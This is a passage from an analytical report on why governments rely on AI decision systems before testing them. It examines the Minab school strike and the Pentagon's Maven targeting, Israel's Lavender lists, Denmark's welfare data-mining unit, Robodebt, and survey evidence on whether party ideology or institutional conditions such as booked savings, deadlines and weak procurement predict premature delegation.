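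The strategy is partly reasonable. An army that takes years to approve software may lose soldiers to an enemy that takes weeks. Hegseth also ordered departments to share data and to justify any refusal within seven days. Had the military enforced that order years earlier, it might have prevented the mistake at Minab, where a crucial note sat in a system that was not linked to the target database. The memo probably did not cause the strike, because Maven was in use long before it and no known waiver from the board played a part. The memo is better evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders valued shortly before the war.

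### The cuts to civilian protection

A year earlier, Hegseth had cut the staff who worked to protect civilians. The Pentagon formalised its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022, after a missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives. Specialists in the regional commands studied where civilians lived and worked, helped update the "no-strike list" of places such as schools and hospitals, and investigated reports of deaths. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

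*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Defense One, reports that in early 2025 Hegseth asked the military's top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme, expecting them to agree that it was "woke". He gave them three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the staff cut, the least severe option, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth cut the programme anyway. The Army's civilian leaders supported closure because they considered the programme redundant. Other critics argued that the laws of war already protect civilians and that extra oversight makes commanders hesitate.

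The commanders put their objection in writing, and the decision-maker overrode it. In Robodebt, officials removed a legal objection from the papers to give a minister what he wanted. Because the commanders gave candid advice, the over-responsiveness that Holmes found in Canberra cannot explain the cuts. Hegseth's beliefs about what makes an army effective explain them better. He told generals he wanted no more "politically correct" rules of engagement, and within a month of taking office he had dismissed the military's top lawyers, whom he has called "roadblocks".

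Reports give different staff numbers, partly because they count different groups. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) draws on an unreleased Pentagon report about the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's training and research hub near Washington.

| Group | Before the cuts | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
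| Whole programme | just under 200 | about two dozen, some part-time | Defense One |
| Whole programme | about 200 | about 90% gone | ProPublica |
| The Center | 40 | 9 | The Intercept |
| The Center | about 30 | exists "mostly on paper" | ProPublica |
| Central Command | 16 | 1 | Defense One |
| Central Command | 10 | 1 | The Intercept |

The figures for the whole programme are consistent, since a fall from 200 to two dozen is a cut of 88%. For the Center, 40 is the better starting figure because it comes from the official report, which counts contractors as well as civilians and troops. The lower estimate may leave some of them out. The Central Command figures are harder to reconcile, as ProPublica gave 10 in March 2026 and 16 in the later article. The higher number appears in the command's request to keep its "full" staff, so it may include vacant posts. In every account, one specialist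 remained, though Central Command had said it needed at least nine. ProPublica adds that the command refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the Iran campaign, but it is unclear whether the new people arrived before the first strikes.

The cuts also left the military less able to learn from its mistakes, because it abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that his command had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. By then US forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran, and he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties.

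Meanwhile the Center built an AI assistant that, in an army exercise, cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97%. Such a tool could help a small staff cover more sites, but the 97% measures only speed. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him.

### The school in Minab

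The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood a few yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once been part of the base. Maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance.

US records still described the building as a military facility. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. Congress's auditors had criticised its weaknesses in 2020.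 The imagery used for the strike was seven years old.

The site was a "deliberate" target, one that planners had chosen in advance, so staff had time to check it. Albergotti, The Decoder and ProPublica describe most of the checks. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry, covers the civilian-harm specialists.

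| Check | What it could have caught | At Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | The building's change of use | The entry still said military |
| No-strike list | A protected school | Unclear whether the school was on it |
| Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence | Old or contradictory sources | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | New walls and a new entrance | Unclear whether anyone compared old and new images |
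| Civilian-harm specialists | Children using the site | They did not assess it |

The "unclear" entries matter because either answer would point to a problem. If staff vetted the site, the vetting failed, and if they did not, someone chose speed over an available check. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

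According to Amnesty International UK, US and Israeli strikes began at 9.45am on 28 February 2026, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles struck it, but *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis from March, puts the number at three.

Maven had suggested about 1,000 targets for that first day, and US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days of the war. That pace does not rule out checking, since 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 people. Fixed buildings can also be checked weeks beforehand, and planners presumably had that long.

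Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to more than 170. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the UN mission counted 157, of whom 123 were children, and Minab's prosecutor counted 156. The mission's figure is the best available because independent investigators reached it months after the confusion of the first days and it almost matches the prosecutor's. Iranian health officials reported more than 165 in the first days, Orenstein gives at least 165, and Democracy Now! reported over 170 in March. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) gives more than 150, including 120 children. A separate UN letter in July mentioned information that at least 168 had died, but not as a final count. The deaths were hard to verify because Iran had shut down the internet and Amnesty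 could not speak to witnesses or families directly.

Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. The investigative group Bellingcat then authenticated video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. On 19 May, Cooper testified that the strike "correlated" with a US attack. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

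The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though accounts of its report differ on which one. EconoTimes quotes it as making a civilian object the object of an attack, and Shalev as launching an indiscriminate attack. The difference bears on what the attackers knew or should have checked. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, so it is hard to dismiss the investigators as partial to Iran.

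### Human error, AI or both

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They said that analysts had built the target list over decades, and that AI would probably have avoided the mistake because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

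Bloomberg's September account changed the explanation of the attack but did not contradict earlier reports about the record. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had drawn on the outdated classification and included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also linked the absence of civilian-harm specialists to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. It did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final call, but he was not speaking for the inquiry.

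If Bloomberg's sources are right, at least some staff let Maven's output decide what they should have judged themselves, which makes Minab a case of delegation even though a commander approved the strike. Their accounts remain second-hand because the Pentagon has not published the inquiry. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes one attempt to obtain it in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections.

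The claim that the record was outdated is well supported, since sources who disagree about AI agree on it. The account of the analyst's lost note rests on the Los Angeles Times's reporting about the investigation. The strike might have happened without Maven, because the site was already in the database and human planners working from the same entry might have chosen it. In 2015, before Maven existed, a US gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people after a series of human and technical errors. Maven may have made a mistake at Minab more likely by adding targets faster than staff could examine them, but showing that would require the full record of who looked at the site and for how long.

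The cuts are a plausible cause for a similar reason. Specialists who map schools and update the no-strike list would have had a good chance of finding a school that had been on maps for 13 years. Yet a defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center. If so, full staffing might not have prevented the strike.

Institutional neglect and ideology seem to have affected different parts of the failure. Neglect accounts for the wrong entry. Hegseth did not create a 1980s database or the gap between intelligence systems. Shanahan called targeting a moribund career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it, so this problem had grown under several presidents. Hegseth's priorities help explain why so few people remained whose job was to question the entry, and why senior leaders pushed for speed.

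### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. Central Command added more public information to its process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

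These changes address the actual mistake and support Albergotti's argument that software could have spotted the school. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so a wrong entry can remain there for the next planner. The changes also give Maven a larger part in checking its own suggestions, even though Bloomberg's sources had complained that staff trusted it too much. A warning helps only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. Central Command could test the new checks by planting known schools and clinics in a practice target list and counting how many Maven flags and how many analysts then remove.

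International rules may not fill the gap. Bot Mutiny reports that the autonomous weapons treaty under discussion at the UN would not cover systems such as Maven, because its definition of an autonomous weapon requires a single system to both select a target and strike it.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

The fullest public account of soldiers approving AI-generated targets with little checking comes from Israel. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was male. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to target.

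According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and then approved it for wide use. If that is true, the army had an estimate of Lavender's error rate and accepted that roughly one in ten of the people it marked might not be a militant. At Central Command, by contrast, nobody could say how often the list was wrong. The Israeli case is therefore closer to Robodebt, where a department had measured its method's errors and used it anyway.

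The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently under its rules and international law. The two accounts conflict directly on what the system did, but less on how targets were checked, because a rule requiring independent examination does not show how long officers spent on each one.

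## Does a government's ideology predict early delegation?

Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal, the DOGE cancellations and the Minab strike became well known because they went wrong, so they are a poor sample for explaining why governments rely on AI too early. In each case, leaders had talked tough about fraud, waste or war beforehand. But many ministers talk like that, and those views may be just as common in governments that had no scandal.

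Studying only agencies that had a scandal can't show whether a minister's promise to crack down on fraud makes one more likely. Suppose 160 of 200 benefit agencies answer to ministers who made that promise, and ten agencies have a scandal, eight of them under such ministers. In 80% of the scandals, the minister had promised a crackdown. But the scandal rate is 5% both with the promise (8 of 160) and without it (2 of 40), so the promise made no difference. Calculating those rates requires including the 190 agencies without a scandal.

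Known failures also come mostly from open countries. An Australian commissioner could compel evidence, Dutch MPs questioned ministers under oath, and a US judge read DOGE's emails. A government without independent courts or a free press can make the same mistakes without leaving such a record.

Better evidence would start from a list of agencies that considered the same kind of system, including those that rejected or delayed it, but no such list seems to exist. With one, researchers could record what each agency's ministers had said beforehand and whether the agency had passed the tests of error rate, legal basis and correction.

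The closest available source is the US government's inventory of its own AI uses, which includes systems whether or not they have failed. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times the number in 2023. But agencies write the entries themselves, and the inventory omits the most relevant cases, the AI that DOGE deployed. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lack some of the risk information that the rules require. Where information is missing, the agency may have skipped a test or only left a field blank.

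### Four beliefs that could lead officials to skip the tests

In 2011 Inger Støjberg, then Denmark's employment minister, made the case for suspecting welfare recipients. According to the news site DKNYT, she called cheating "deeply antisocial" and said that it would help destroy the cohesion of the welfare society if nobody fought it. An official who shares this view may expect most flagged claimants to have done something wrong, and so see little need to check how many are innocent. Hellen Mukiri-Smith, a researcher at Amnesty International, told Fortune (2024) that Denmark's surveillance of claimants "risks targeting, rather than supporting the very people it was meant to protect". A more basic objection is that fraud is rare. Holmes heard evidence that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule.

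Støjberg wanted to protect the welfare system from cheats, whereas DOGE's staff wanted a smaller state, with less spending and fewer agencies. Brookings quotes DOGE's aim to "use modern technology" against "waste, fraud, and abuse". People who want fewer officials tend to see AI as a way to replace them, and the officials who leave may include those who would have checked its output. Brookings also gives reasons to doubt that cuts help the government use AI. Tying AI to job losses may make the remaining staff more reluctant to adopt it, and the cuts of early 2025 came when many of the government's AI specialists were recent hires, who are the easiest to dismiss. It is unclear how many of them left.

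Faith that technology solves administrative problems is less partisan. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised that AI would help deliver "the highly responsive government the American people expect and deserve", and Brookings notes that President Biden's administration had also made adoption a priority. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has tracked what governments got for their money. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) describes how Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, after which total crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat for several years. This does not prove that the cameras failed, because crime might have risen more without them. But officials who are sure that a system works are unlikely to set up the comparison that would show whether it does.

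American states seem to have the same habit. Nearly every state has piloted AI in some form, but only seven have established ways of judging its value to the public, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. The figures come from Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026), which reports that very few states combine AI in their core work with robust measurement.

Hegseth's memo of January 2026, which claims that "speed wins", is the plainest expression of the belief that rivals will win a technology race. Of the four beliefs, this one gives the most direct reason to skip tests, because it implies that the time they take is dangerous. Ünver and Feldstein (2023), in *Sources of ai innovation*, object that seeing AI as a contest between the United States and China gives an incomplete picture of how and why other countries acquire it. That is a good argument against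 using the race to explain adoption in general, but a weaker answer to Hegseth, who runs the armed forces of one of the two rivals. Smaller countries may also race each other. Feldstein cites Ünver's suggestion that when one country gets cheap Chinese surveillance technology, its rivals may turn to the same suppliers to catch up.

Of the four beliefs, only the wish for a smaller state is mainly right-wing. The other three could appeal to ministers of almost any party, so it is doubtful that right-wing governments delegate earlier.

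### How Denmark's centre-left built a fraud detection unit

In November 2010, Denmark's centre-right government agreed on 29 measures against benefit fraud with the nationalist-right Danish People's Party and the Christian Democrats. When the opposition questioned a bill that came out of the deal, Støjberg replied that the Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party broadly supported it and also wanted tighter checks at airports. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but later events supported her claim.

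A coalition led by the Social Democrats took office in October 2011. The following year parliament created Udbetaling Danmark, a national agency that took over many benefit payments from municipalities. DKNYT reports that the law passed by 96 votes to 8. Finn Sørensen, of the left-wing Red-Green Alliance, complained that the government was carrying out its predecessor's policy with little regard for citizens' legal protection. He objected in particular that Copenhagen would have to hand over sensitive personal data with names attached.

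In February 2015, the social affairs minister, Manu Sareen, proposed letting the agency combine public registers to check benefits, including those paid by municipalities. Sareen belonged to the Social Liberals, a centrist party governing with the Social Democrats. The bill became law, according to its record in the Danish parliament, Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om Udbetaling Danmark* (2015). The law funded a new data unit, which Sareen told parliament would cost 14 million kroner in 2015 and 16.7 million a year from 2016.

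The unit would send municipalities lists of cases to examine and adjust its matching based on how those cases turned out. In a written answer, Folketinget's *L 148 endeligt svar på spørgsmål 2*, the minister said it was decisive that the lists be relevant and that municipalities could handle the number of cases. Using case results is a sensible way to improve a list, but the results cover only people the unit has already flagged, and they arrive only after the launch. An agreement published by the digitisation agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, called for an evaluation of the unit to begin in 2016, when it was already operating.

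The unit continued after a centre-right government took over in June 2015. *Presentation Of The Data Mining Unit* (Jacobsen, 2020), a set of slides, reports that the unit was using machine learning by 2020 and lists registers of housing, income, tax and health services among its data sources. A critical submission to the Danish parliament stated that the agency was processing data about almost everyone in Denmark.

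Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) concluded that the Danish agency's algorithms risked discriminating against disabled people, people on low incomes, migrants and refugees. Its researchers examined four of about 60 algorithms using only redacted data, so they could show a risk but not how often it led to a wrong accusation. In Denmark a flag leads to an investigation, whereas in the Netherlands it could stop a family's payments at once. The Danish case is therefore good evidence that a centre-left government will build such a system without first measuring its errors, but it is weak evidence that the system did as much harm as the Dutch one.

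Støjberg's argument may explain why the policy survived two changes of government. Social Democrats depend on voters' willingness to pay for generous benefits, and voters may be less willing if they think others are cheating. A party can therefore support strict checks to defend the welfare state.

### Systems that outlived the governments that started them

Other European welfare systems have also kept running after a different party took power. The table shows who was in power when each system or unit began and who kept it. It includes Robodebt for comparison.

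| System | Government at the start | Later governments that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| France: scoring of family benefit recipients, about 2010 | Centre-right | Socialist, then centrist |
| Sweden: fraud scoring in social insurance, 2013 | Centre-right | Led by Social Democrats |
| Netherlands: childcare benefit risk model, 2013 | Centre-right Liberals with Labour | Centre-right coalition without Labour |
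| Denmark: data unit, 2015 | Social Democrats with Social Liberals | Centre-right, then Social Democrats |
| Australia: Robodebt, 2015 | Conservative coalition | None (the same coalition ended it) |
| Britain: risk model for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, 2022 | Conservative | Labour |

Four of the six systems began under governments of the right or centre-right, but this is weak evidence that such governments delegate earlier. The centre-right governed much of western Europe in the early 2010s, when software of this kind became available, so it would have started most new government systems of any kind. The list also consists of systems that became controversial, so it has the same selection problem as the main cases.

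None of the centre-left governments in the table ended a system it had inherited. This is weaker evidence of their beliefs than Denmark's new law, because a government can keep a system running without thinking about it. The Dutch Labour Party did more than keep a system running, since one of its politicians, Lodewijk Asscher, was Minister of Social Affairs when his ministry began to pay for the tax authority's extra checks.

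### Party and police technology in the United States

The United States is a better place to test the influence of party, because thousands of local governments make their own decisions and control of many switches between parties. The available studies measure attitudes, police budgets or the spread of equipment, but none measures whether officials tested a system before relying on it.

Party affects opinions about regulation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI. In 2023 the figures were 84% and 68%, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. The parties differed much less in what they expected AI to do. Of all the officials, 52% felt too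 poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

Horowitz and Kahn (2021) surveyed 690 local officials for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* and found that those who felt familiar with AI were more likely to approve of its uses, including facial recognition. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since people who like a technology tend to read about it.

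Voters' views of AI in policing depend somewhat on party. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues gave 4,200 American adults descriptions of a police AI tool, randomly varying whether the user was the local sheriff or the FBI, whether the tool predicted crime or searched case files for police misconduct, and whether the agency had the means to use it well. Democrats somewhat preferred the tool that monitored officers and Republicans the one that predicted crime, though the evidence for this was modest. Democrats supported both uses more overall. Respondents trusted the sheriff more than the FBI, but the agency's readiness to use the tool had no detectable effect on their views. If voters generally react this way, a politician of either party loses no support for launching a system too soon until it fails in public.

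Opinions do not necessarily change what police forces do. *The partisanship of mayors has no detectable effect on police spending* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) covers mayoral elections in medium and large cities, nearly 400 of them over 30 years according to Gov1. One method compared cities where a Democrat narrowly won with cities where a Democrat narrowly lost. Such cities should be alike in most other ways, so later differences between them are probably due to the mayor's party. The researchers found that the mayor's party had no detectable effect on police spending, staffing, crime or the number of arrests.

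If a mayor's party does not affect police budgets, it may not affect technology purchases much either. This is only an inference, because a city can buy software without visibly changing its total budget.

Individual officers show a similar pattern. Ba, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Political diversity in U.S. police agencies*, matched staff lists from 99 of the 100 largest local forces with voter records. Police were generally more Republican than the places they served. But in Chicago and Houston, Democratic and Republican officers facing the same circumstances behaved almost identically.

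The size of a place seems to matter more than its government's ideology. Horner, Walthall and colleagues (2025) surveyed leaders of 1,307 local governments in 2024 for *Michigan local leaders report significant increases in police surveillance technology use*. Among places that fund a police service, police used drones in 15% of the smallest and 67% of those with more than 30,000 residents. Since big American cities mostly vote Democratic, a simple count would make Democrats look like the early adopters, even if the real cause were money and staff.

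Some Democratic cities have moved towards surveillance. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but Coda Story later reported that it, Chicago and New Orleans were among the cities turning to surveillance technology because voters were anxious about crime. Democratic-leaning states also lead in passing laws about AI, according to Dawson, Desouza and Picavet (2026), but those states have younger and wealthier populations too. A state can also regulate AI heavily and still use a lot of it.

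### Democracies buy surveillance technology too

Researchers have better data on types of government than on parties, although most of it concerns surveillance. Feldstein's 2019 index, based on public documents, shows AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. The article *Politics doesn't determine whether a government uses advanced AI surveillance* quotes his conclusion that regime type is "a poor predictor" of which countries adopt it, and names defence spending as a better one.

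By Feldstein's 2022 update, 97 countries had AI surveillance tools, and 52 of them were democracies. Those totals don't show what share of democracies had the tools, and democracies may also be easier to count because their purchases are more often public. Of the 67 countries he called swing states, which are weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features, 44 had AI surveillance. He did find a strong relationship between restrictions on political freedom and later abuse of the technology.

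Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict his. They collected 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021, and report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, relative to other advanced technologies such as robotics. In absolute terms, strong democracies bought more. Among the 100 largest economies, they averaged 18.2 purchases and the others 8.5. After allowing for GDP and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to import the other technologies from a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller, or about half a point. So they buy surveillance AI about as often as strong democracies of similar GDP and distance from the seller, but buy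 less of other advanced technology.

The seller matters more. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to strong democracies, relative to its sales of other technologies. For the United States, the difference was close to zero. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of political unrest, but strong democracies did not.

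By contrast, *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (Ünver and Ertan, 2024) found that China's exports between 2010 and 2020 were not associated with democratic decline in the countries that bought them. *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, an earlier paper by Ünver and Ertan, found that the United States and China both sell to democracies and autocracies. These studies cover high technology more broadly, which may hide a pattern confined to surveillance.

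The strongest evidence about motive comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compared local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition, quarter by quarter, across Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. To test whether something else, such as economic growth, drove both, the researchers looked at unrest that they could predict partly from the weather, which affects protests but gives police no reason of its own to buy software. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Because all the data come from China, they cannot show that a democracy would have acted differently.

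These findings do not fit well with the idea of premature delegation. Weather that usually leads to protests led to fewer of them where police had already bought more facial recognition, so the software seems to have done what its buyers wanted. The harm came from its purpose. Errors would matter to a protester whom police mistook for someone else, but a more accurate system would be worse for protesters as a group.

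### What ideology changes

Under Biden, US federal agencies had to give details of AI uses that "control or significantly influence" decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Trump's budget office narrowed the requirement to uses whose output is "the principal basis" for a decision. Among the systems that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 175 kept their high-risk label, 32 lost it and eight gained it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the downgrades, the stated reason was that the AI's output was not the principal basis for the decision.

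The total number of reported uses rose 69% in the same year, after also growing under Biden. Clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the increase. The change of party seems to have had little effect on whether agencies adopted AI, but it removed some sensitive systems, several in policing, from the category that requires the most checks.

The evidence on whom governments target supports the same conclusion. The study of mayors found no partisan effect on the number of arrests but some evidence of a modest effect on their racial composition. In the survey experiment, the parties differed over whether AI should watch the public or the police. At the humanities endowment, the administration chose to cut grants connected with diversity because of its beliefs.

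Ideology also influences what officials count as success. Success meant savings for Robodebt's managers, cancellations for DOGE and speed in Hegseth's memo. Each measure followed from a belief about what the government was for, and none recorded how many people or buildings the system had wrongly flagged. Influencing the choice of measure is the most plausible way for ideology to cause premature delegation.

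The evidence that ideology determines whether a government automates at all is much weaker. Denmark's centre-left built its own system, centre-left governments elsewhere kept the ones they inherited, and nearly every American state has tried AI, whichever party governs. It is harder to say whether ideology makes governments skip tests, because none of these studies recorded whether governments had run any. A moderate effect could have gone undetected.

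## Which institutional conditions predict early delegation?

Governments of the left and the right have both automated welfare checks, so a minister's party does little to predict which agencies will skip the tests. How an agency budgets, hires, buys software and treats objections may predict this better. Inquiries into the main cases and research on how governments buy AI point to seven conditions. Nobody seems to have measured how often each one leads to premature delegation, but each has a plausible mechanism and can be roughly checked against the cases.

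### Savings and deadlines

An agency books savings when it counts them in a budget before collecting them. After that, a test of its software can do little for the agency except reveal a shortfall. Suppose the agency expects the software to find 100,000 debts of A$1,000 each, or A$100 million. If a trial before the budget shows that 40% of the debts are false, the agency budgets for A$60 million and has no shortfall. If it runs the same trial after budgeting for A$100 million, it must find A$40 million elsewhere or disregard the result.

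Human Services ran its Robodebt pilot after the government had announced the savings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments write down the assumptions behind savings forecasts and give them to the Department of Finance, which could test them while costing the proposal. Welfare may be especially prone to savings being announced too early. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Commissioner Holmes found that officials generally regarded the social security portfolio as a reliable source of savings.

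When a deadline is too short for manual work, officials compare the software with missing the deadline instead of with a person's work, and almost any software does better than that. DOGE had 30 days for a job that would have meant reading more than 2,500 contracts a day. The Robodebt proposal included 866,857 reviews, which would have taken about 43 years at the old rate of about 20,000 files a year.

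Short deadlines also weaken scrutiny by ministers. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Australian cabinet's expenditure committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks before the 2015 budget. Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. Ministers could not examine each one, so they relied on a checklist that stated, among other things, whether a proposal needed legislation. A false answer on the checklist was enough to get Robodebt approved, although it was unlawful.

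Overwork can lead to early delegation, but officials can also use it as an excuse. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) examined 16 people involved in Robodebt and found that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. Many, almost all of them senior, said they had been too busy to pay enough attention to the scheme's legal, ethical and operational risks. The taskforce accepted that workloads were heavy but said that senior officials are the ones who can make time for review.

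### Deference and legal advice

Over-responsive officials leave out the reasons against what they think a minister wants, so the minister hears no objections and assumes there are none. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) traces part of the background to reforms that began in the 1980s, including limited-term contracts for agency heads, but leaves open whether they made officials too responsive. He is more definite about Human Services, where officials played down the pilot's results because they sensed that a deputy secretary did not want bad news. When a director asked about recording the scheme's risks, a deputy secretary reportedly screamed at her "not to put it in writing".

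Officials can even defer to a wish that the minister never expressed. Mulgan writes that Morrison stated a preference for avoiding new legislation, and Holmes had reached a similar view. The anti-corruption commission accepted Morrison's sworn evidence that he had not, and every official from the two departments who gave evidence agreed that he had not said it to them. Their evidence on this point is fairly credible, since several were under investigation themselves and could have shifted blame by saying that Morrison had asked for it. If the commission is right, officials inferred the wish from Morrison's public toughness and the budget timetable, and he could not correct them because he did not know they had done so.

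Legal advice is the easiest safeguard to use against premature delegation, because a lawyer needs no data and can answer before anyone has written any software. It fails if nobody asks for it, if someone pressures the lawyer, or if the answer never reaches the decision-makers. All three happened in Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission blamed the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law" and its failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly. Social Services' lawyers advised against averaging in 2014, but ministers did not see their advice. Holmes found that the more favourable 2017 advice was wrong and that officials had pressured the lawyer who wrote it.

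The anti-corruption commission concluded that if anyone had sought competent, independent legal advice before the proposal went to the cabinet committee, ministers would very likely not have approved the scheme without new legislation, "if at all". Inquiries rarely make findings about what would have happened without a particular failing, so this is strong evidence that legal advice matters. But the 2014 advice was competent and changed nothing, so how advice reaches ministers matters as much as its quality. The commission suggested attaching a formal written opinion to the budget papers so that officials further down the chain could not leave it out.

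### Expertise and purchasing

When an agency loses its experts, it loses the people most likely to notice a wrong output. Central Command had one civilian-harm specialist left when it planned the strikes on Iran. Other agencies never had such experts. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities, conducted between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. One city's privacy specialist said that her department asked vendors how well their models performed but did not know how to judge the answers. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

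Buying AI can also delay testing. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a vendor's system, so they often discovered its faults after agreeing to pay for it. Several employees regretted the terms they had accepted.

Many purchases avoid review. Cities typically let staff use a government payment card to buy anything below a certain price, on the theory that expensive purchases are the risky ones. Price is a much worse guide to risk for AI than for office furniture, since a free chatbot can influence a decision about someone's benefits without the checks that a large purchase gets. In one city, the IT department often learned of cheap tools only after other departments had bought them. Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. Cities also adopt contracts that another government has negotiated, often without changing the terms, and vendors add AI features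 to software that a city already uses.

Staff can bypass purchasing by using a chatbot on their own initiative. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees, found that individual use exceeded official adoption in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and South Africa. Among education workers in the EU, 86% used AI, but only 22% reported that their organisation had adopted it. Most of this use may be harmless, such as drafting emails. The gap matters if staff use the same tools to assess cases, because an agency cannot measure the errors of a system it does not know its staff are using.

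Mandatory review helps only if the reviewer can reject a purchase. In one of the seven cities Johnson and colleagues studied, a vendor told the IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy did not accept that answer, so she turned the product down. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and most were fairly large, so their results are better evidence of how purchases get past review than of how often this happens.

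### People who cannot fight back

Complaints help a government find errors with little effort, because the people the system has misjudged report them. When they cannot complain, errors stay hidden and the system looks more accurate than it is. Officials may also be more willing to experiment on people who are unlikely to sue.

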